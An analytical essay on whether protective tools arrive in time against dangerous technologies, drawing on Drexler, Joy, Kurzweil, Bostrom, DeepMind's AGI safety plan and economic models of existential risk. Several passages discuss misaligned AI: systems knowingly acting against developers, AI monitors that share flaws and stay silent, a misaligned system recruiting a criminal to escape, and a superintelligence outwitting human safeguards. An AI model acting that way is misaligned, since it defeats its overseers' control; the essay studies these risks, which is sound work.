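# Whether Safeguards Arrive Alongside Dangerous Technologies, and What AI Takeoff Scenarios Assume About It

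## What the claim says and how to test it

Co-development means that a dangerous capability and the tools to manage it arrive at about the same time. Almost everyone who forecasts advanced artificial intelligence takes a position on whether this will happen, often without saying so. Some forecasters assume that an AI system able to find software vulnerabilities will also fix them, and that one able to design a virus will also have a vaccine ready. Others assume that one AI system will advance rapidly while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) criticises a widely read scenario of AI catastrophe for making this second assumption.

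Here, a protective tool is anything that prevents, detects, limits or repairs the harm a technology can do. Examples include vaccines, software patches and methods for making AI systems themselves safe.

In public debate, the claim usually takes a simple form. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' chains of reasoning about AI risk, records it as the argument that people will build advanced AI gradually and learn more at each stage, so they can add guardrails at each stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already taken the opposing view in *Existential Risks* (2002), writing that genetic medicine would bring better cures and vaccines, but "there is no guarantee that defense will always keep ..."

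### Three strengths of the claim

"The safeguards will arrive in time" can mean that somebody invents the tool in time or, more strongly, that people are using it in time everywhere it is needed. It can also mean that the tool, once in use, is good enough to stop the harm. People are protected only if this third claim is true, and it is the hardest to show. Evidence of invention is easy to find because inventors produce papers, patents or prototypes, and it can be mistaken for evidence that the tool is in use or that it works well enough.

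Bostrom's own example shows that a safeguard can be invented and installed and still fail to protect. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones.

Safeguards can also take too long to install. Buterin lists air filtration, ultraviolet light and rapid virus detection as defences against an engineered plague, but he grants that many such measures look technically feasible yet unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline. With AI misuse, installing a safeguard "everywhere" also means covering every developer's models. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for very capable AI: if one developer protects its models and another does not, an attacker can switch to the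 unprotected one. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, make this worse, because a developer cannot add a safeguard to copies already on other people's machines.

In early 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, described the gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" as a critical challenge (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). His concern is whether safeguards are put in place and work well, so a list of newly invented safeguards would not answer it.

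Whether a tool is good enough depends on who is attacking and what resources the attack takes. A filter that stops a teenager may not slow down an intelligence service. The resources needed to attack successfully, compared with those needed to defend successfully, are usually called the offence-defence balance. Shah and colleagues propose testing safeguards by having a team try to break them. They would give the team unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers do. They concede that such tests measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that nobody yet knows how to turn that measurement into an estimate of overall risk.

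A fair test of co-development must therefore establish, for each danger, when a working safeguard existed, when people were using it where the harm could happen, and how much harm still occurred.

### Accidents, misuse and misaligned systems

One also has to know which danger the tool is for. Shah and colleagues sort dangers by what it takes to counter them, looking mainly at which actor, if any, intends harm.

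In an accident, nobody intends the harm. The paper's example is an AI agent that runs a power grid without information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a blackout. Testing, staged release and automatic checks on the system's actions work well against such accidents, for the same reasons they work against human error.

In deliberate misuse, the adversary is the user, who might, for instance, direct an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. The tools for preventing this keep bad actors away from the capability. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting access and protecting its parameters from theft. Tools outside the model also count, such as patching the threatened infrastructure faster.

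The remaining danger is an AI system that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. Shah and colleagues suggest treating such a system as a company would treat an employee it does not trust, by limiting its permissions, logging its actions and monitoring it constantly. But the monitors will often be AI systems too, and they may be misaligned in the same way and not report what they see.

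The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), groups risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as damage to the labour market. This works for a survey of harms but suits the question of co-development less well, because "malfunction" leaves open whether anything in the system is working against the people trying to fix it. Shah and colleagues also have a category of structural risks, for harms that arise between many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault, but they set it aside because nearly every case needs a separate remedy. They also warn that real cases can fall into more than one category. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape.

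Progress against one danger can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will also do it for a terrorist. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Still, a forecast that "alignment research is keeping up" covers only the risk from misaligned systems, and the risk of misuse may be growing even if the forecast is right.

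### Takeoff and why its speed matters

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts many years.

The reason to expect such a period is that AI systems can do AI research, and better systems do it faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this process. In the model, takeoff starts when an AI system automates machine-learning engineering and ends when a system surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027. During takeoff, the laboratory in the model uses half of its computing power to make AI more capable and 5 percent to make it safe.

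People disagree about whether anything like this will happen. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects fast takeoff outright. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, took a more guarded position between these two in a September 2023 talk at the AI company Anthropic. He thought it was a real possibility, but no more than that, that software progress would run ten times faster once AI could do all of a laboratory's research. A year would then bring a jump about as large as the one from GPT-2, which wrote shaky paragraphs, to something close to GPT-4, but starting from a system already as good as the laboratory's own researchers.

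Takeoff speed matters for co-development because protection requires practical work as well as research, such as running trials, fitting air filters and training hospital staff. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that testing and physical bottlenecks limit how much even a superintelligence can speed up progress, except in digital work where tests are quick. The paper uses this as an argument against fast takeoff. But if software capability falls under the exception and fitting air filters does not, danger can speed up while physical work delays protection. A job that takes 18 months is a small part of a ten-year takeoff, but it would take up the entire takeoff in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

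AI progress can be smooth without being slow. Shah and colleagues base their safety plan on the assumption that AI will advance without large sudden jumps relative to the effort and computing power that go into it, but they explicitly do not assume any limit on how fast it advances in calendar time. The popular argument that developers can add guardrails "at each stage" may therefore be right that there will be stages, but each one might last only three weeks.

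### The window of vulnerability

Bostrom wrote of a "period of vulnerability" between the development of a dangerous technology and the deployment of adequate defences. More exactly, the window of vulnerability is the time between the first realistic chance of serious harm and the moment adequate protection is in place. Four quantities are enough to estimate it:

window = (date the tool exists + installation time) − (date the danger first appears + diffusion lag)

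Installation time is the time needed to deploy a working protective tool wherever it is needed. Diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading laboratory and its availability to many others. A result below zero means that protection was in place first. The "date the tool exists" is the date of the first version that is good enough, so a vaccine that fails to protect half the mice does not count.

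The lag exists because a new AI capability is expensive at first and then quickly becomes cheap. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner observes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", and in her account it can start before the capability exists, as soon as researchers can clearly forecast it. The lag can also collapse if thieves steal the model, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already widely available much better at hacking.

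In an example with illustrative numbers, a dangerous capability appears in a leading laboratory at month 0 and reaches many others at month 9. A protective tool is ready at month 2 and takes 18 months to install. In a second version with faster research, the tool is ready after half a month and the capability spreads in three months, but installation still takes 18 months.

| Months | Ordinary pace | Faster research |
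|---|---|---|
| Danger first appears | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion lag | 9 | 3 |
| Tool exists | 2 | 0.5 |
| Installation time | 18 | 18 |
| Protection in place | 20 | 18.5 |
| Window of vulnerability | 11 | 15.5 |

The window grows from 11 months to 15.5, even though defensive research becomes four times faster and the danger spreads only three times faster. Research took just two months to begin with, so speeding it up saves only a month and a half. The faster spread cuts the protective diffusion lag from nine months to three, a loss of six months. Installation would have to shrink to 13.5 months to keep the window at 11, and to two and a half months to close it.

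So speeding up both sides equally can lengthen or shorten the window. It shortens the window when inventing the tool takes longer than the danger takes to spread. If the tool in the example needed 30 months of research instead of two, the window would be 39 months at the ordinary pace and 25 months with research and diffusion both three times faster. Bostrom had this situation in mind when he argued that superintelligence would shorten the period of vulnerability to self-replicating nanomachines, since he thought a defence against them much harder to develop than the machines themselves. Even then, because installation still takes 18 months, speeding up research and diffusion equally cannot bring the window below 18 months.

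The same arithmetic applies to differential technological development, Bostrom's term for deliberately speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences to be deployed before offensive capabilities became available to many independent powers. Defences are deployed on the date the protective tool arrives plus the time needed to install it, and offensive capabilities become available to many powers on the date the danger arrives plus the lag. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, prefers "coceleration", the acceleration of safety and capability together. He means safety very broadly, across the whole of society, and it must be that broad because coceleration confined to research would produce the results in the right-hand column of the table.

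This analysis applies to dangers that must spread before they do harm, which includes most misuse. Toner says explicitly that her buffer does not address AI systems that seize control themselves. A misaligned system can do damage in the laboratory that built it on the day it first works, so the diffusion lag is zero. Installing the safeguard may also be much faster, since there is only one building to protect. Suppose installation takes one month and the tool arrives at month 2. The window is then three months. If research runs four times as fast, the tool arrives after half a month, but installation still takes one, so the window shrinks to a month and a half. That shorter window contains more AI progress than the original one, because six weeks at the new pace produce as much as six months at the old.

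Outsiders may not notice that the window has opened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, notes that laboratories are best placed to track how far AI is speeding up AI research, and that inferring it from outside would be far less reliable. Davidson had the same concern about rival laboratories, which can estimate one another's computing power but not their software progress. He also expected existing alignment methods to start failing at about the time the acceleration began. He proposed that a laboratory have its protective measures working by the time it sees an early warning sign, and pause if they are not ready by then. One such sign would be making three years' worth of software progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2023, in less than 18 months.

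## The argument that defences grow with dangers

One general reason to expect defences to arrive in time is that attackers and defenders draw on the same knowledge. Anyone who learns how to build a new weapon also learns much of what is needed to defend against it, and people who see the danger coming will want that defence. Writers worked out this argument and most of the objections to it between 1986 and 2006. Their main example was nanotechnology, the engineering of machines from individual atoms and molecules, but the dispute included artificial intelligence from the start.

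### Active shields and who builds them

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines able to make almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that tough, omnivorous replicators could spread and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He proposed "active shields", automated defences that would fight dangerous replicators much as white blood cells fight bacteria.

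Nobody knew how to design such a shield, so he had to argue that one was possible without describing it. He started from defences that already work. Cells use molecular machines against viruses, bodies use cells against bacteria, and societies use police against criminals. Molecular defenders have survived a billion years of arms race, though he granted that they have often failed. He then questioned why attackers should be expected to win, since both sides in each contest are similar systems that developed by similar processes. The defender also fights on home ground, with prepared positions, detailed local knowledge, stockpiles and allies.

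Drexler also considered what one power could do with engineering software that works a million times faster than human engineers. After using it for a year, that power could base its shields on a million years' worth of engineering. Drexler thought this might be enough to prepare for every threat that physics allows.

The argument depends on a single power taking the lead. Drexler expects a "leading force", controlled by one government or a group of them, to develop assemblers first and gain an overwhelming military advantage. If the outcome of an arms race then looks doubtful, the leader will probably use its strength to stop opponents from catching up. The shield would then face only attacks prepared in secret inside protected territory. Drexler does not try to predict the outcome of an open-ended race between several powers with assemblers, and he thinks a stable balance between them is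 too much to hope for, because falling a single day behind could be fatal.

Drexler is describing what a strong, careful and well-meaning leader could achieve on purpose, not forecasting what will happen if everyone carries on as usual. Even this leader would face the danger before having a defence against it. Drexler writes that dangerous replicators will be "far simpler to design than systems that can thwart them", as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The leader can also build the shield only with tools that already make dangerous replicators possible.

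Much of his plan aims to get through that gap. The leader would keep early replicators behind several walls or in space, and would design them to stop after a fixed number of copies or to need synthetic "vitamins" found only in the laboratory. The public would get assemblers that could build only what their makers had programmed them to build. Researchers would get sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would incinerate their contents if anyone broke in. Engineers and hobbyists could use these to test shields against threats until they found a defence that reliably worked. The leader might even destroy the records of how it made the first assemblers. These measures would gain time, but he expects others to develop assemblers independently in the end.

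Unlike most protective tools, his shield might be quick to install once finished, because it would be made of replicating machines, which he expected to become abundant within days. By contrast, somebody has to make and fit each air filter. Software comes closer, since a patch costs almost nothing to copy, but people still have to install it.

### The dispute over an unprepared world

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reread Drexler's book in 1999 and found some of its safeguards naive. Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from older weapons because their products can replicate. He added that nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach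 of small groups and individuals.

Bill Joy warned that an immune system for the biosphere might develop autoimmune problems and attack the biosphere itself. He thought the technologies were too powerful for anyone to build shields against them "in the time frame of interest", and that even if people managed it, the side effects of developing the shields would be at least as dangerous as the original threat. He compared such shields with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned shield against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke thought that local systems might stop all but a few percent of missiles, at vast expense, but he called a national umbrella nonsense. Clarke suspected that total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would by then have produced weapons far worse than missiles.

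Joy concluded that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies, a policy he called relinquishment. As precedents, he cited the United States, which unilaterally abandoned biological weapons, and the international conventions that followed on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder this time, because companies were developing the new technologies for sale and no clear line separated civilian from military work.

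Some of his objections to shields are stronger than others. He gives reasons for thinking that a shield could misfire, but he offers little support beyond Clarke's guess about missiles for his claim that its side effects would be "at least as dangerous". The objection about time is the most serious for co-development, and Drexler had already partly conceded it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real, and noted that he often defended Joy against people who thought them technically impossible, but he opposed giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the outcome of a long trend towards smaller machines, pursued in many projects with different aims, and that banning it would push the work underground and leave the deadly expertise to terrorists and other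 irresponsible people.

In another objection, he later wrote that calls for relinquishment appeal to people because they picture future dangers let loose in "today's unprepared world". He argued that defensive knowledge would grow as well, and that by the time anyone could release destructive nanobots, police nanobots would exist to fight them. Buterin's 2025 criticism of AI 2027 has the same form.

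Kurzweil offered the computer virus as a test case. People had feared that increasingly sophisticated viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences had developed too. He put the damage at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit from computers and networks, though he gave no source for that figure.

Kurzweil's criticism is fair against any forecast in which attackers improve while defenders stand still. The future world will differ from today's, as he argues, but it may still lack the particular defence people need. For instance, he expected antiviral technologies based on nanobots to close the opportunity for engineered viruses during the 2020s. As of December 2026, nobody has such nanobots, but the design of biological molecules has advanced a great deal.

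Kurzweil did not think defenders could relax. He wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment, with nanotechnologists agreeing not to build machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also discussed a design in which replicators have to get their instructions from a secure central server, and he called for regulation, computer-assisted surveillance and technological immune systems. Later he argued for vastly more investment in defence. The *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* notes that in October 2005 he and Joy jointly argued in *The New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which vaccine researchers could also have used. He would have had little reason to object if he had been confident that defenders always gain as much from open knowledge as attackers do.

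### Society as a brake

Both men started from the technology and worked out what it would do to society. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, called this tunnel vision. In their view technology and society shape each other, so a forecast that leaves out courts, customers, regulators and protesters will usually be wrong. They recalled the physicist R. M. Langer, who in 1940 predicted household nuclear power and cars with nuclear engines the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974 experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100.

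Their best recent example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s the industry looked unstoppable to both its supporters and its opponents. Within a few years it faced regulatory obstacles in Europe, protests in India and boycotts in Asia. Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a genetically engineered maize, and dealing with crops contaminated by it was costing hundreds of millions.

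Brown and Duguid also argued that dangerous systems can help people protect themselves. Biotechnology laboratories compete and cooperate, and their staff constantly watch one another's work. This makes leaks less likely and easier to trace, and it spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures. Similarly, the internet spreads computer viruses quickly but also lets their victims find cures. Early runaway replicators would be weak and would depend on special environments that people could control.

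This is a good argument against treating disaster as inevitable, but it applies better to some dangers than to others. A consumer boycott can restrain a seed company, which needs buyers, permits and a reputation, but not somebody planning a massacre, who needs none of these. Safeguards also tend to come late. The authors admire the organisations and laws that Americans created at the start of the twentieth century, but these answered social troubles that had built up over previous decades. The nuclear institutions they praise came after Hiroshima. Joy likewise thought the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, had begun roughly 15 years too late.

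Brown and Duguid also offered technical reassurance, which has not lasted. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. They reported that experts at a conference on humanoid robots in 2000 were asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, and settled on zero. However, they claimed only that technology was unlikely to destroy humanity, and accepted that it might well do great damage.

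### Kurzweil's exception

Kurzweil (2006) described how each new technology could protect people from the one before. Nanobots could deal with engineered viruses, and intelligent technology could deal with rogue nanobots. In each case the defence works because it is more intelligent than the threat. He had no comparable answer for a "rogue intelligence that is greater than our own intelligence", and said that people could not do much about such a system if it were bent on destroying them.

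His best suggestion was that society should embody good values, such as openness and democracy. He expected advanced AI to emerge within human civilisation, partly inside people's bodies and brains, and thought it might therefore share those values. He admitted this was not foolproof. In present terms, he described the goal of alignment but gave no method for reaching it.

This exception weakens his general argument more than he seems to have noticed. He relies on AI to protect against nanotechnology, and on nanotechnology to protect against engineered disease. If nothing protects people from a hostile AI, the other protections are only as reliable as the AI.

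Kurzweil's reason can be disputed. The *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* quotes him as writing that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable", because a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. The review objects that this does not hold if the strategy lies in how people design the greater intelligence to begin with. Drexler had suggested another solution in 1986. He expected people to use intelligent machines to check and balance one another, as institutions do. Humans would then not have to outwit a greater intelligence themselves.

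Drexler himself wrote, about engineering, that spare parts make a system safer only if they fail independently, and that a dozen of them do no good if they share a fatal design error. Shah and colleagues have the same worry about AI monitors. Drexler's remedy was to use components designed independently by different people. It is an open question whether AI systems built by similar methods from similar data would be independent enough, and his analogy with courts and governments cannot settle it.

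### If the attack is easier to invent

In 2002 Bostrom agreed with Drexler that replicators would come before a defence against them, because they are easier to develop. He thought states might still enter an arms race with one another even if defenders got ahead of terrorists. He cited an argument that nanotechnology would give rivals stronger reasons than nuclear weapons did to arm quickly and to strike first.

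He then imagined that one laboratory has just built an assembler. Designs for dangerous replicators may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers of their own. He concluded that the only option is to stop the technology from spreading until reliable countermeasures are in place. Most countries might agree willingly. If some refused and persuasion failed, he thought other states would have to use or threaten force, even against a country that had attacked nobody. This is close to what Drexler wanted from his leading force, but it is more explicit about coercion.

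Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology because he expected it to speed up the development of defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually in either case. His advice is sensible if they survive those dangers, and Kurzweil's exception is a reason to doubt that they will.

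Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers the possibility that some dangers have no defence. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. But people might well see a long run of white and grey balls even if the urn held a few black ones.

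His main illustration is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined history, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass are enough. Szilard cannot warn his colleagues without spreading the secret, and other physicists would find it anyway. Governments cannot remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Many cities are destroyed, and in the optimistic version the survivors live without glass or electricity and under constant surveillance.

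Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from acting illegally, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have widely varying motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

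Easy mass destruction is only one way the hypothesis could come true. A technology might give powerful states a strong incentive to strike first. It might lead millions of people to each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as a much worse version of global warming would. Or it might contain a hidden flaw. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. A similar mistake about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere would have been catastrophic if ignition had been possible.

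A vulnerability of this kind closes when protective technology becomes good and affordable enough. Bostrom notes that for some dangers, perhaps including nuclear weapons, no such technology may be possible, however much money and talent go into defence. The remaining options are mostly political, and he considers much stronger preventive policing and global governance. In some scenarios, surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invents the dangerous technology.

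He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The remedy could also do harm. A worldwide surveillance system used against the people it was meant to protect would be a political version of the autoimmune disease that Joy feared.

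### What shared knowledge can and cannot do

Attackers and defenders often use the same science, which helps explain why a danger and its remedy might appear in the same period. But this does not determine which comes first, because different tasks can take very different amounts of work even with the same tools.

Suppose, for illustration, that designing a dangerous replicator takes ten years of human engineering and designing a shield takes 10,000. If two groups start together at human speed, the shield arrives almost 10,000 years after the replicator. If both groups instead have software that works a million times faster, the replicator takes about five minutes and the shield takes a little under four days. The gap shrinks to less than four days, which is the benefit Bostrom expected from early superintelligence, but the replicator still comes first.

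The order changes only if the defenders start early. In this example, a head start of four days would be enough, so Drexler was right that a short exclusive lead can matter a great deal when engineering is very fast. But Drexler also wanted to test promising shields in Earthlike environments in space. If those tests take a year and software cannot shorten them, the leader needs a head start of a year and four days, and has to keep everyone else away from assemblers throughout that time.

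Defenders may also have to obey rules that attackers ignore. Kurzweil pointed out that a terrorist does not need Food and Drug Administration approval to release a virus, while researchers working on treatments have to follow regulations. He estimated that these regulations delay new health technologies in the United States by five to ten years. Regulators could shorten the delay in an emergency, but that would not happen automatically.

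### Who pays for protection

People also have to want protection enough to pay for it in time. In a panel discussion printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil argued that people would respond better to a worse threat than they have to computer viruses. Viruses mostly destroy files, so people are fairly relaxed about them, yet they still keep them under control. He expected the effort against a lethal engineered pathogen to be "hundreds of times more intense". In his earlier reply to Joy, he also said that more people write computer viruses because the viruses rarely kill anyone.

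The second point is plausible for ordinary vandals, though not for Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The first point depends on when the effort begins. Antivirus makers have been able to study many attacks, none of which ended the internet. Bostrom observed that a threat to human survival leaves no opportunity to learn from the first failure. He added that protection against such threats is a global public good. Markets may supply too little of it because everyone benefits whether or not they have paid. People may also fail to fear a kind of disaster they have never seen.

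Fear can come from a warning as well as from a disaster. Brown and Duguid remarked that people who predict doom sometimes prevent it, because society hears them and acts. They hoped Joy would be proved wrong this way. But "hundreds of times" is a guess about how hard people will try once they are frightened, and even a great effort can be too late if it begins after the release of a pathogen. The premise is most convincing for dangers that first appear while they are still small enough to survive.

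### Home ground and the single breach

Most of the advantages that Drexler attributed to the defender exist only once the defence is in place. The whole body can mobilise against a germ because it already has an immune system. Until someone installs a shield, the defender has no prepared positions or stockpiles. His home-ground argument is a reason to think that an established shield could hold, but it is not evidence that one will be established in time.

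Kurzweil worried most about nanobots that spread unnoticed before they attack. Ordinary runaway nanobots would spread slowly enough for people to see them coming. The stealthy ones would first scatter through the biosphere while using only one in every thousand trillion carbon atoms, too few for anyone to notice. At some trigger, they would begin copying themselves where they were and destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. Multiplying by a thousand trillion takes about 50 doublings, so each would last less than two minutes. It would then be too late to start designing a defence, so a self-replicating immune system would already have to be in place. Kurzweil conceded that such a system would look just like the first stage of the attack.

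Defenders also face the familiar complaint that an attacker has to succeed only once. If each attempt gets through with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even very good defences do badly when attempts are numerous:

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of a breach in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
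| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

How much harm a failed defence allows depends on the weapon. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build a weapon. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, most cities and civilisation itself would probably survive. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The weapons are equally hard to build, but only the biological agent requires a defence that almost never fails.

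Defenders can improve their odds by adding layers. If three independent barriers each stop 90 percent of attempts, together they stop 99.9 percent, which moves the defenders from the top row of the table to the bottom. But if all three barriers have the same flaw, an attacker who finds it gets through all of them, and the defenders may be little better off than with one barrier.

A shield can also stop an outbreak after a release, even if it doesn't destroy every replicator. If the number of replicators doubles in each period and the shield then destroys a fraction f of them, the number changes by a factor of 2(1 − f), so the outbreak shrinks whenever f is more than one half. That is far easier to achieve than 99.9 percent, and it helps to explain how bodies survive infections that they fail to keep out. But the shield has to be working early. At the pace of Kurzweil's stealthy attack, each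 replicator would become about ten billion after one hour without a shield.

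## Formal models of the race between danger and protection

The writers who argued about shields, from Drexler to Bostrom, disagreed over how fast a danger spreads, how long a defence takes to build, and how hard people will try, but they rarely specified these quantities. Economists and AI researchers have since done so in formal models. These models can show what would have to be true for protection to arrive in time and which quantity matters most, though they cannot prove that it will arrive in time.

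### Safety as something a rich society buys

Economists tend to treat protection as a good that people pay for. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether faster technological progress makes it more or less likely that humanity ever goes extinct or suffers an equally permanent loss. They work with a hazard rate, the chance per year of such a catastrophe given that it has not happened yet. If δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance of surviving until time T is

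S(T) = exp(−∫ δ(t) dt), with the integral running from 0 to T

A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year leaves humanity a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Humanity can last indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total.

Suppose first that the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then means less time at each level, including the dangerous ones. This raises the chance of survival if later levels are safe enough. If they are not, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed. Stopping permanently also leads to catastrophe, because society then faces the same hazard every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs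 again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster.

None of this gives a reason to think that later technology will be safer. For that, the two economists add a planner who can spend on safety. The hazard becomes

δ = δ̄ × Aᵅ × xᵝ

A is the level of technology, measured as the most that society could consume. The planner chooses x, the fraction of A that people consume. The rest goes to safety, for instance through a ban on a risky process or a system for detecting pandemics. The exponent α sets how strongly technology raises the hazard when nobody spends on safety, and β sets how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard.

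Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so people can lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and putting the gains from better technology into safety. If β were not greater than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the whole gain, the hazard doubles. If people instead hold consumption constant and put the gain into safety, x halves and the hazard falls to 2 × ¼, or half, of its old value.

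A growing society in this model therefore always has the resources to become safer. Whether it does so depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A further dollar is worth C^(−γ) to somebody who already consumes C. With γ at 1.5, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of the next dollar to about 35 percent of what it was. A poor society accepts risk in order to consume more, but as it gets richer, it becomes less willing to do so because extra consumption matters less and it has more to lose. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the hump-shaped curves that economists draw for pollution.

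Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1, which is where most macroeconomic evidence puts it. An optimal planner balances the benefit of consuming one percent more, which is proportional to C^(1−γ), against the damage from the added risk, which is proportional to the hazard times the value of civilisation's future. When γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks as consumption grows while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard has to shrink too, eventually exponentially. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, and when γ is below 1, it settles at a positive level. In both cases the yearly risks add up without limit.

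The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, and today's hazard is about 0.1 percent. For roughly the first hundred years, the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard keeps rising. The hazard begins to fall only in about 2049. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. A sudden leap that brought technology forward by ten years would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

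Even a planner who makes no mistakes leaves a window of vulnerability a century long, because a poor society values consumption more than safety. The hazard then falls slowly. With these values, the paper's formula for the long-run decline gives 0.4 percent a year, so the hazard takes about 170 years to halve. If AI made growth ten times faster, halving would still take 17 years, while a takeoff might last 18 months. The model also assumes that the planner's decisions take effect immediately, with no time needed for installation.

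The result that speed is safe also requires everything to speed up together, and this condition matters more for co-development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what happens when it fails. Suppose the hazard is A × x and protection follows its own timetable, so that x falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology advances. If technology, A, grows as (1 + t) to the power ½, the total risk over all time is 2, which leaves a 13.5 percent chance of survival. If technology accelerates so that the power becomes 1½, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

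Danger may also come from developing a technology, as in Bostrom's urn. The hazard then includes the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Without a planner, acceleration lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1 and makes no difference if ζ equals 1. Speed itself does harm only if ten experiments at once are more dangerous than the same ten in sequence. A planner who responds well makes speed safe for a wider range of ζ, but the paper does not estimate ζ. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

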